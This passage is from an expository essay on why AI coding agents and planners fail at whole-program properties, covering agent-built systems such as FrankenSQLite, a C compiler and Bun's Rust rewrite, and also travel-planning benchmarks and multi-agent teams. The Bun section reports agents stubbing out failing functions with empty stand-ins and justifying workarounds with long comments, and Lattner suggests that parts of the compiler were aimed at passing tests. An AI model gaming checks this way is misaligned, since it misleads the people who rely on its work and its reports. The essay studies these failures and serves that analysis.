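Instruction files could plausibly help, because a project's written rules are easier to check locally. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues didn't assign the files at random, and teams that write them may be more careful in other ways or use better models. The researchers describe their result as a hypothesis for others to test. In a separate sample of company repositories, developers had never modified 74% of the instruction files after adding them, so few teams seem to have kept their instructions up to date.

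An increase in complexity after adoption also doesn't prove damage, because the extra commits added features, and a program that does more usually needs more code. Agents also differ in how they write code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and human programmers on real pull requests. Claude Code's changes had a median nesting depth of four levels, compared with three for the other agents and the humans, and were much larger.

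Agents can write simpler code when given measurements of its complexity. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a plug-in that measures the functions an agent has just changed and gives the agent a short report before it continues. The agents reworked most of the functions named in the reports, and their code became simpler. They did this without new training, much as Ma and colleagues' agents changed what they worked on when given a test suite.

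The evidence that simpler code helps the next programmer is less clear. Pan and colleagues found some association between simpler changes and later success, but none of the six properties they measured predicted when an agent's earlier work would hinder later work. A team that optimizes a complexity score could get code that scores well but is no easier to change.

### Merged and reverted changes

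Companies often judge AI coding tools by how many changes developers merge and how many they later undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, output had nearly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The added requests were larger than earlier ones, so the increase did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces.

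Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, nor did a larger share need fixes after merging. This is good evidence against a large increase in obvious breakage, and it comes from many months of work on a large commercial product, which no benchmark in this area can match. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than correcting it. Changes from the last few months of the study also had little time to cause problems.

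Two faults from the invoice service show how the measures differ. The tenth route deletes invoices without a login check, and the refund feature has its own copy of the tax calculation.

| Measure | Missing login check | Copied tax calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new feature | Miss it | Miss it |
| Tests of earlier features | Miss it, because the other nine routes still work | Miss it, because nothing has changed yet |
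| Success on the next task | Misses it unless the task involves access to invoices | Can reveal it if the task changes the tax rules and its tests cover refunds |
| Complexity score | Falls slightly, because the code has one step fewer | Rises slightly if the copied lines contain branches |
| Maintainer's review | Can catch it if the reviewer compares the routes | Can catch it if the reviewer knows the original function |
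| Revert rate | Rises only after someone discovers the hole | Probably never rises, because a programmer would correct the copy |

Careful review is the only measure in the table that could catch both faults before they cause harm, but reviewers at the company had less time for it. He and colleagues found that pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

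*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Their human reviewers looked at a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Fewer comments could mean that the code needed fewer corrections or that reviewers were reading it less closely. In the second case, a steady revert rate would partly reflect faults that nobody had found.

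## Complete systems written by agents

In 2026, programmers used AI agents to write a database engine, a C compiler and a new version of a JavaScript runtime, each at least 100,000 lines long. All three did well on large test suites. But the database was thousands of times slower than the one it imitated, and the compiler produced slow machine code and accepted invalid programs. The runtime went into everyday use, and few people noticed the change.

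### A database that read every row

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Jeffrey Emanuel built FrankenSQLite, a rewrite of it in Rust, with a group of autonomous agents, according to the project's website, *The Monster Database Engine*. In March 2026, a programmer benchmarked the rewrite, which by then had 576,000 lines and passed its tests. It took 1,815 ms to look up rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row. SQLite took 0.09 ms, which is about 20,000 times faster.

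Suppose the invoice service keeps its data in such a database and asks for the total of invoice 57. The database stores the invoices in a B-tree, ordered by a key. The top page of the tree lists ranges of keys and says which page to read next for each range, and following these directions leads to the page with the right row. Before the search starts, a component called the query planner decides how to find the row:

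1. It reads the condition in the query, here "id = 57".
2. It checks whether "id" is the key of a tree.
3. If so, it issues instructions for a tree search, in which each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows.
4. If not, it issues instructions for a full scan, which reads every row and compares its id with 57.

In SQLite, an integer primary key is the key of the table's own tree, so the planner chooses a tree search. FrankenSQLite also recorded which column was the primary key, but its planner didn't use that record and chose a full table scan.

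Both methods return the same total, so a test that checks only the answer passes either way. Most such tests use only a few rows, so a scan is about as fast as a tree search. The documentation for a later version, FrankenSQLite's *fsqlite*, has an example that adds one user, Alice, looks her up by primary key and confirms her name. A better test would be easy to write. It could check the query plan, which SQLite can print, and require a tree search, or it could time the same lookup on a small table and a large one.

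The scan explains only a small part of the delay, though. The benchmark did 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows. A scan examines 100 rows per lookup and a tree search needs about 7 comparisons, so the scan does about 14 times as much work. That leaves a factor of about 1,400 unexplained. The table would need roughly 370,000 rows for the scan alone to cause the whole 20,000-fold gap, because 370,000 / log₂(370,000) is about 20,000.

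The absolute times support the same conclusion. Each lookup took about 18 ms, or 0.18 ms per row examined. A processor can execute several hundred thousand instructions in 0.18 ms, and comparing two numbers takes only a few.

The rest of the delay came from many smaller inefficiencies. FrankenSQLite copied and recompiled a query each time it ran, whereas SQLite lets a program compile a query once and run it many times. The rewrite also allocated new memory for every page it read and reloaded the table descriptions after each statement. It forced changes to disk after every statement, but that mainly slows down writing. Several of these delays occur once per query, however many rows it examines, so fixing the planner alone would probably have made the lookups much less than 14 times faster.

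A reviewer looking at one function could easily defend any of these choices. Copying data, for example, avoids errors caused by two parts of a program sharing it. The slowness becomes obvious only when someone runs the whole engine and compares its speed with SQLite's.

A March copy of FrankenSQLite's README, possibly from an earlier version than the one in the benchmark, describes a larger disconnect. According to the README, the components for B-trees, page storage and crash recovery had extensive tests, but a normal database connection did not yet use them. It kept the tables in memory and saved the entire database to a file. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a demo similarly passed its tests without using the library it was supposed to demonstrate. FrankenSQLite's README, however, disclosed the problem and said that the rest of its text described the goal.

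By April, the project's website listed a component for benchmarks and for comparing results with SQLite's, and version 0.4.4 was out by September. The March figures may not apply to these later versions.

### A compiler that builds Linux

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C. They worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and can build databases, video software and a working version of the Linux kernel.

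Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback for the agents. The test suites consisted of hundreds of independent programs, so a failure pointed to a specific problem. But when the agents compiled Linux, they learned only that the kernel as a whole did not work. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler built the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had built. If it failed, the agents could move more files back to GCC until they found the faulty ones.

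This method turned a test of the whole kernel into a test of a few files at a time. But some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding these pairs took a further search through combinations.

Carlini lists these limits of the finished compiler:

- It cannot produce a small enough version of the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that part.
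- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still have bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's instead.
- It builds many projects but cannot yet replace a standard compiler.
- With all optimizations on, its machine code is less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off.
- Its own source code is reasonable but well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

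The first of these failures involves a property of the whole program. The new compiler could produce correct 16-bit instructions, but they came to over 60 KB, and Linux allows 32 KB. Linux enforces the limit, and Carlini says he tried hard to fix several of the problems on his list, so missing feedback can't explain this failure. He had also asked for an optimizing compiler, and one agent's job was to make the compiled programs efficient, so efficiency wasn't a forgotten requirement.

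Toward the end of the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every change and stricter rules for accepting it. This helped the agents test their work, but he reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing behavior when he tried to improve the compiler further. Pan and colleagues found the same weakness in much smaller projects.

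Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, read the source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) praises the agents for keeping a consistent architecture across subsystems and compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He says the first major commit already contained the basic architecture. No test required that architecture, so the agents got a system-level property right without a direct check.

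Lattner attributes the architecture to training on decades of compiler code, including GCC and LLVM. Next-token prediction can evidently teach a model a good overall design when many programs share it and their authors have documented it well. Lattner also considers compilers unusually suitable for AI because they have clear layers and tests with definite answers.

Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. He expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and says its list of reported bugs appears to confirm this. However, he infers this aim from the finished code, and the same shortcuts could appear if the model couldn't produce a more general solution.

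Derek Jones, another experienced compiler writer, found an optimization that had no effect in a few small tests of an LLM-generated C compiler. If a program computes a × b twice and neither number has changed, a compiler can reuse the first result, which is called common subexpression elimination. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Jones reports that the compiler contains code for this optimization, but the machine code it produced still repeated the calculation. The compiled programs gave correct answers, so ordinary tests would pass. A test for this fault has to inspect the machine code or measure its speed. In a mailing list message, *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Jones adds that noticing a missing optimization takes very different skills from writing one.

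Jones also found that the compiler misses many errors. For example, it accepts two variables with the same name in the same scope, and arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. His figures of 351 files and 531 lines per file imply about 186,000 lines, so this is almost certainly the compiler that Zhao and colleagues tested for SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues pointed to the compiler's test suite, which had no invalid programs, while Jones blamed the training data, because published C code has usually been compiled and so contains few such errors.

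Both explanations could be true, and an experiment could test which matters more. Jones mentions a free collection of tests for the rules in the C standard that a compiler has to enforce. If agents fixed the problem soon after receiving those tests, the main obstacle would have been a lack of feedback rather than what the model had learned.

Jones's analysis also includes a version of the independence baseline. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time, the chance that all 351 are right is 0.9³⁵¹, or about 10⁻¹⁶. At 99% per file, the chance is 2.9%. Dividing the compiler into 32 phases of 11 files improves the odds if someone can test each phase separately. One attempt at a phase succeeds 31% of the time (0.9¹¹), so 13 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct version. All 32 phases would then be correct about 72% of the time (0.99³²).

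The agents could repair a faulty file, which was more efficient than starting again. But both methods depend on tests that can distinguish a correct phase from a faulty one, and the phase with the ineffective optimization would have passed on the first attempt.

### A runtime copied from a working program

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. People download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the developers' own account of how agents translated it from the language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, has a stake in the story because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation.

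Sumner wanted to reduce memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. In Zig, programmers have to arrange each release themselves, and a reviewer may need to follow the memory through many functions to confirm that the program releases it exactly once. Rust's types record which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and the compiler checks the code against them. The types work like the certificates that make a system-level property locally checkable.

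The agents translated a complete existing program, 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, file by file, keeping its architecture and behavior. Before they began, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating common patterns. Agents then traced how the program used every field of every data structure and recorded how long each field's memory had to remain valid. An agent translating one file could look up these facts without reading the rest of the program.

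Sumner first tried the process on three files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had to compare the new file with the original and check that it followed the guides. For later changes, a reviewer saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released the same memory as soon as that section of code ended. The library would then have used the memory after it had been released, and released it a second time. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer caught the fault before the merge.

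The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to make the components compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped within hours.

Bun's test suite could check the new program without changes, because its tests are in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation after 11 days, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He confirmed that the tests were running and says nobody skipped or deleted any. The change added about a million lines and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

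The tests still missed some faults. By July, the developers knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. In one, an agent had used a temporary value of 64 where the original had a much larger number. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test would need an enormous project to reveal this fault, but a reviewer could have spotted the different number by comparing the two files.

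Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of release builds, the versions that users receive. As a result, refreshing a page during development failed in some projects, even though the developers' debug builds worked correctly.

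Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, 2026. It started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version, but the developers had so far released it to other users only as a preview. Claude Code is a demanding test, but it uses only some of Bun's features, so its smooth switch is little evidence of whether the others work.

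The new version also made improvements that the original tests didn't require. It fixed 128 bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster in the developers' benchmarks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of these gains came from Rust, and others from work the team did after the merge. The developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a system that constantly feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes.

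### Comparing the checks with the faults

The hypothesis concerns checks during training, but these projects only reveal which checks the agents had while they worked.

| Program | Property | Check during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrankenSQLite | Queries return the right rows | Yes | Passed its tests |
| FrankenSQLite | Lookups are fast | None in the tests it passed | 20,171 times slower than SQLite |
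| C compiler | Valid programs compile and run correctly | Yes | 99% on most test suites |
| C compiler | The compiler rejects invalid programs | Apparently none | It accepts many |
| C compiler | Old features keep working | Yes, stricter near the end | Still broke frequently |
| C compiler | The 16-bit code fits in 32 KB | Yes, Linux enforces it | Over 60 KB |
| C compiler | Subsystems share a consistent architecture | No test, but one agent reviewed the design | Good, according to Lattner |
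| Bun | Behavior matches the old version | Yes | 19 known regressions, all fixed |

The slow lookups and accepted errors fit the idea that agents neglect what nobody checks. The broken features and oversized 16-bit code fit it less well, because the agents had feedback on both and still failed. The compiler's architecture is also a counterexample, because it turned out fine without a test. There may be many more such cases, since reviewers are more likely to mention a missing property than one that turned out fine untested.

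Bun's developers also avoided most of the design decisions that the other two projects required. The Zig program already had suitable algorithms, and a line-by-line translation preserves them even if the agent doesn't know why the original author chose them. According to its README, FrankenSQLite used SQLite's source code only to learn how the database should behave. Its agents had to design their own planner, and a description of correct behavior doesn't include the requirement that a lookup avoid reading every row.

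But the projects differed in too many other ways for this comparison to establish a cause. The Bun project used a newer model than the compiler project, had about eight times the budget, and was supervised daily by the person who had written the original. All three projects also became well known because their results were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed on programs of this size. A fairer test would be to give two groups of agents the same model, budget and test suite, and have one group translate SQLite file by file while the other designs a replacement.

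## Plans that obey each rule and fail as a whole

Travel plans are much smaller than compilers or databases, and a program can check most of their rules separately. This lets researchers measure how often a model follows each rule and how often it follows all of them in the same plan.

Suppose a traveler wants a day trip with a museum, lunch and a boat tour for at most €150, and a model proposes this:

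| Time | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–10:00 | Train to the city | €40 |
| 10:30–12:30 | Museum | €20 |
| 12:30–13:30 | Lunch | €25 |
| 14:00–16:00 | Boat tour | €30 |
| 16:30–18:30 | Train home | €40 |

The 08:00 train exists, the museum is open at 10:30, and the restaurant serves lunch. A reviewer can confirm each of these facts from a single row. The reviewer has to compare two rows to see that the traveler will be late for lunch, because the restaurant is a 20-minute walk from the museum. Checking the budget requires all five rows, which add up to €155, €5 over the limit. The excess can't be traced to any one row, and a cheaper choice in any of them could fix it.

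Time conflicts are locally checkable here because the rows are in chronological order, so a reviewer only has to compare each row with the next. The budget becomes locally checkable if every row includes a running total, which serves as a certificate. But if the traveler had asked for the cheapest possible day, the reviewer would have to read the whole plan and also confirm that no other combination of trains, restaurants and tours costs less.

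### Two scores

Researchers usually report two scores, which *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the micro and macro pass rates. The micro rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans meet, and the macro rate is the share of plans that meet all their constraints.

The macro rate can be far below the micro rate even when every constraint is local. Suppose a model writes 100 plans with ten constraints each and meets 90% of the constraints. The macro rate is 0% if the model breaks one constraint in every plan, and 90% if it breaks all ten constraints in ten of the plans. If each constraint were met independently with probability 0.9, the expected macro rate would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For n constraints per plan and a micro rate of p, the macro rate lies between max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) and p. A large gap between the two rates is therefore not by itself evidence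 for the training hypothesis.

### From TravelPlanner to the newer benchmarks

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days, with up to 13 kinds of constraint. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo met every constraint in 0.6% of its test plans when it had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself, and in 4.4% when the researchers supplied this information.

Later benchmarks have more detailed schedules, and newer models do much better on them. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. A program runs 21 checks in eight groups, such as opening hours and correct arithmetic, and also checks the traveler's personal requests. The composite score is the average of the share of groups passed and the score for personal requests, which is 100% if the plan meets them all and 0% otherwise. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues,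 2026) shows a plan that scored 93.8% on this measure but failed because it scheduled one attraction twice. The plan failed one of the eight groups because of the repeat, so its composite score was the average of 87.5% and 100%.

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 150 tasks in which each booking limits the times available for the others. Many of the tasks have only one valid itinerary. *TREK* (2026) tests newer models on 533 solvable requests and scores each plan on whether it avoids invented facts, is physically possible, and meets all the traveler's needs.

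The table compares the results with the independence baseline. For DeepPlanning and TREK, a "rule" is a group of checks that a plan passes or fails as a unit.

| Benchmark | Planner | Average share of rules met | Independence baseline | Plans that met every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, easy requests, information supplied | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepPlanning, travel | GPT-5.2 | 88% | At most 31% | 35% |
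| DeepPlanning, travel | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | At most 24% | 61.5% |
| WorldTravel | GPT-5.2 | 78% | At most 23% | 33% |
| WorldTravel | People, on 30 tasks | 94% | At most 67% | 78% |
| TREK | GPT-5.6 | 77% | 42% | 46% |

The baselines marked "at most" are upper bounds. The DeepPlanning baselines treat the eight groups as equally difficult, which can only raise the product. The WorldTravel baselines assume six hard constraints per task, the fewest any task has.

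Every planner beat its baseline, so broken rules tend to cluster in the same plans. In the two rows from Qwen's March 2026 *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on both the eight groups and the personal requests, yet produced far more fully correct plans. Its imperfect plans failed an average of 2.9 of the eight groups, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2. Since one fatal flaw makes a plan about as useless as three would, a traveler would prefer Opus 4.6.

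The amount of reasoning matters too. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 got only 0.4% of travel plans fully right. GPT-5.5's performance at completing whole Lean repositories also depended on reasoning effort.

However, the table doesn't rule out a difficulty with fitting steps together. The individual rates come from complete plans, so any such difficulty has already lowered them. If a model tends to fail to account for the budget when choosing hotels, both its budget score and the baseline fall. A more direct test is to compare constraints on one step with constraints on the whole plan.

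### Local and global constraints

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tests two older models on 120 TravelPlanner requests. GPT-4o met 66% of the local constraints, such as a type of hotel room, but stayed within the total budget only 52% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 57% and 44%.

The order of the requests also mattered. GPT-4o met the budget 63% of the time when it arrived in a second message, but only 47% of the time when it came first and a local request followed. Many plans that had been within budget exceeded it after the model made the local change, much as coding agents break old features while adding new ones. In other tests, the second message added a preference that the traveler wanted met only "if possible", and the budget could not cover it. GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of these cases.

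Scope may not be the only reason budgets are harder. Xie and colleagues set each budget from the cost of a person's plan for the same request, so that few plans would fit. An equally tight price limit on a single hotel might also be hard to meet.

The original TravelPlanner results also show that global constraints are not always hard. With all the information supplied, GPT-4 Turbo met the budget in only 25% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. But it never repeated an attraction and avoided repeating a restaurant about 90% of the time, although both of these rules also cover the whole trip. It followed house rules such as "no pets", a local constraint, in only 32% to 44% of plans. To avoid a repeat, a model only has to compare each new choice with the earlier ones, whereas staying within a budget may require giving up a good hotel on the first night to pay for a flight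 on the last day.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. A run could contain several errors. In 80 travel runs, they counted 101 failures to make the plan work as a whole and 86 violations of unstated local constraints, such as booking four seats on a flight with two left. The difference was larger in 60 shopping runs, with 52 failures on the whole cart and 21 violations of unstated local constraints. In the shopping tasks, the model has to choose a set of products with the lowest total price, and a more expensive item can lower the total if it qualifies for a coupon. All three models that the researchers compared across difficulty levels did worse as the tasks added price limits and then coupons.

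In WorldTravel, GPT-5.2 broke rules about single activities more often than the rule about travel between them. It left enough time to get from one activity to the next in 75% of tasks, but scheduled long enough visits in 50% and respected booking slots and opening hours in only 34%. Some of the single-activity failures may still come from conflicts between activities. If lunch runs late, a model may move the museum visit to a time when the museum has no free slot, and the checker will record a fault in the museum visit.

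The way feasibility falls as constraints are added is better evidence that models have difficulty with whole plans. Averaged over ten models, 36% of WorldTravel plans were feasible when they had six or seven hard constraints, 18% with eight or nine, and 3% with ten or eleven. If each constraint had stayed equally difficult, the 36% rate would imply about 27% and 19% for the tasks with more constraints. So individual constraints became harder to meet as their number grew. This could happen to any planner, since every fixed booking leaves less room for the rest, so it doesn't show that training is responsible.

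Missing information does not explain these failures well. On the 30 tasks with the most fixed bookings, GPT-5.2 produced 11 feasible plans when given all the opening hours, available slots and travel times in one structured list, and 11 without the list.

### Solvers and checkers

If the difficulty lies in combining constraints, another program can take over that part of the work. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) has GPT-4 translate a request into code for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. For the day trip, the method would work roughly like this:

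1. The model defines variables for the choices, such as which train, which restaurant and when lunch starts.
2. It translates each requirement into a formula. The five costs must add up to at most 150, and lunch must start at least 20 minutes after the museum visit ends.
3. Z3 searches for choices that satisfy every formula at once.
4. If it finds some, they become the plan. If it proves that none exist, the traveler has to relax a requirement.

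The model can translate the requirements one at a time, and Z3 handles their interactions.

The model can also do the planning itself, with a checker reporting which constraints the finished plan breaks. *TriFlow* (2025) combines staged planning by GPT-4o with up to eight rounds of corrections. It met every constraint in 91.1% of 180 TravelPlanner requests, while GPT-4 Turbo planning alone did so in 4.4% of the same set. TriFlow matched or slightly beat the previous best method, FormalVerify, which appears to be the one that uses Z3. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but its budget results in Oh and colleagues' tests suggest that it would also have done far worse than TriFlow on its own.

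Checking the whole plan matters more when several planners divide a trip, because parts that are each affordable can together exceed the budget. In *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025), a program checks each part against local constraints and the merged plan against global ones, then returns any violations to the model. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that a coordinated group of agents passed 36.8% of TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for a standard single agent.

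Xiao and colleagues used a score for the whole plan to guide a search. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with its parameters unchanged, wrote several complete itineraries, and their scores determined which partial plan it extended next. On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, this raised the share of fully correct plans from 10.4% to about 22%. The share reached 33.8% when the search also recorded how well groups of choices, such as a flight and a hotel, had done together in earlier attempts.

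These gains suggest that much of the difficulty with known constraints is searching for a combination that works and noticing when one doesn't. A model can understand every rule and still not reliably satisfy them all in one attempt.

Reinforcement learning can improve the model itself. In *CARL* (2026), it raised the share of TravelPlanner plans in which the small model Qwen3-8B met every constraint from 2.2% to 45.0%, and a version designed around the constraints reached 56.1%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 8.3%. The scores on the eight commonsense constraints show how the whole plans improved:

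| Training | Constraints met | Independence baseline for all eight | Plans that met all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 72.7% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| CARL | 97.3% | 80.3% | 81.7% |

Whole plans improved almost exactly as much as the individual rates predict. This fits the hypothesis that rewarding a property in training shrinks the deficit, but these averages don't show whether global constraints improved more than local ones.

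Solvers and checkers can enforce only the constraints they are given. The researchers who used Z3 wrote the translation steps and sample code from TravelPlanner's training requests, so GPT-4 didn't have to discover which kinds of constraint mattered. In *TREK*, 94.9% of GPT-5.6's plans were free of invented facts and 86.3% were physically possible, but only 50.7% met all of the traveler's stated and implied needs. If a traveler mentions that her father uses a wheelchair, and the model doesn't turn this into a rule about stairs, Z3 can return a plan that satisfies every formula but includes a bell tower with no elevator.

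## Teams of agents

Several agents can share a job that is too large or too slow for one. Carlini's 16 agents, for example, wrote their C compiler in parallel. A manager agent or a person splits a job into subtasks and gives each to a separate agent, which works in its own context window. The agents don't see one another's reasoning, so they learn about the rest of the project only from messages and shared files. The manager can accept each part once it passes the tests for that part.

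A team of agents can produce a bad result even when each agent does its own part well. Two agents may make incompatible assumptions about code they both use. Several agents may compete for a limited resource, such as a budget or a test machine. Or an agent may notice a problem outside its own subtask and leave it for someone else.

### Two patches that fail together

Suppose two agents start from the same copy of the invoice service, where the function "total" returns an invoice's amount in euros. Agent A changes the function to return cents, which avoids rounding errors, and updates all the code that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B adds a rule that a supervisor must approve any invoice over €500. B's code calls "total" and compares the result with 500, and one of B's tests confirms that a €60 invoice needs no approval.

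| Version of the code | "Total" for a €60 invoice | Approval needed? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's copy | 6,000 | No such rule yet | A's pass |
| B's copy | 60 | No | B's pass |
| Merged | 6,000 | Yes | A's pass, B's fail |

The agents edited different files, so the merging software reports no conflict. Agent A updated every existing call to the function, and agent B used the function as it worked at the time. But the merged service requires approval for every invoice over €5.

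Rerunning B's tests after the merge reveals the fault, unless B tested the rule with a stand-in for "total" that always returns 60. Programmers often use such stand-ins to test one function at a time. A stricter contract that made euros and cents different types could catch the fault without any test, because the compiler would reject the merged program.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) is a benchmark for failures of this kind. It uses hidden tests to find faults in patches that separate agents wrote and that merged without conflict.

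### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents with single agents on 652 tasks. Each task is to add two features to an open-source project, and the researchers wrote a joint solution to confirm that the features are compatible. In the paired condition, each agent receives the description of one feature and works on its own copy of the project. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code. The researchers then merge the two patches and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

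| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Both conditions require the same two features to work, so the size of the task can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because a single agent that understands a project tends to get both features right, while two agents must each understand it separately. The single agent also reads both descriptions and sees its own earlier changes. The gap therefore reflects both missing information and any weakness at coordinating.

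In a small follow-up with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent brought one feature and succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. If all failures came instead from clashes between pairs of agents, it would imply 32% and 10%, because three agents form three pairs and four form six. The actual results lie between these predictions, so adding agents lowered success more than the extra features alone would have.

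Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't help them produce a working result. With messaging, the share of GPT-5 pairs that succeeded after a standard merge rose from 14% to 20%. When the researchers used further tools to resolve conflicts, the share was 28% with or without messaging. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent that had been told about its partner's work but proceeded as if that work didn't exist.

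These models date from 2025, and a newer one also has trouble with parallel work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that didn't know about each other. When a program simply joined their changes, the pairs passed 10% of one set of tasks and 51% of another. When another model reconciled the changes, they passed 16% and 54%, so smarter merging fixed only a few of the failures.

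Dividing work among agents can help or hurt. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a main agent with subagents passed 18 of 20 hidden tests on one part of a project, while a single agent passed 5. But on part of another project, the team passed 46% of the tests and the single agent passed 66%. In 7 of 70 runs, at least five hidden tests that had been passing failed after the main agent edited a subagent's module.

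### Competing for a shared resource

The paired agents in CooperBench had compatible goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight, but their shared computing budget can't cover them all. Each agent knows how much its own user's jobs matter. In the comparison condition, a single coordinator receives everyone's requests.

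Two other simulations involve urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic and programmers who want their changes merged before a release. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the best possible result. Agents in the separate condition could message one another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
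|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In a fourth simulation, agents filled a shared food order or booked a group trip. The coordinator fulfilled one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With the group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agent then kept the request 73% of the time,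 compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

The coordinator in this comparison has more information than the separate agents, but it also has a different job. It is supposed to weigh everyone's requests, while each agent was asked to help one person. If an agent cancels its user's job to make room for a more important one, the group gains, but the user may feel badly served. Some of the loss therefore comes from what the users asked for, and would occur even if every agent did its job perfectly.

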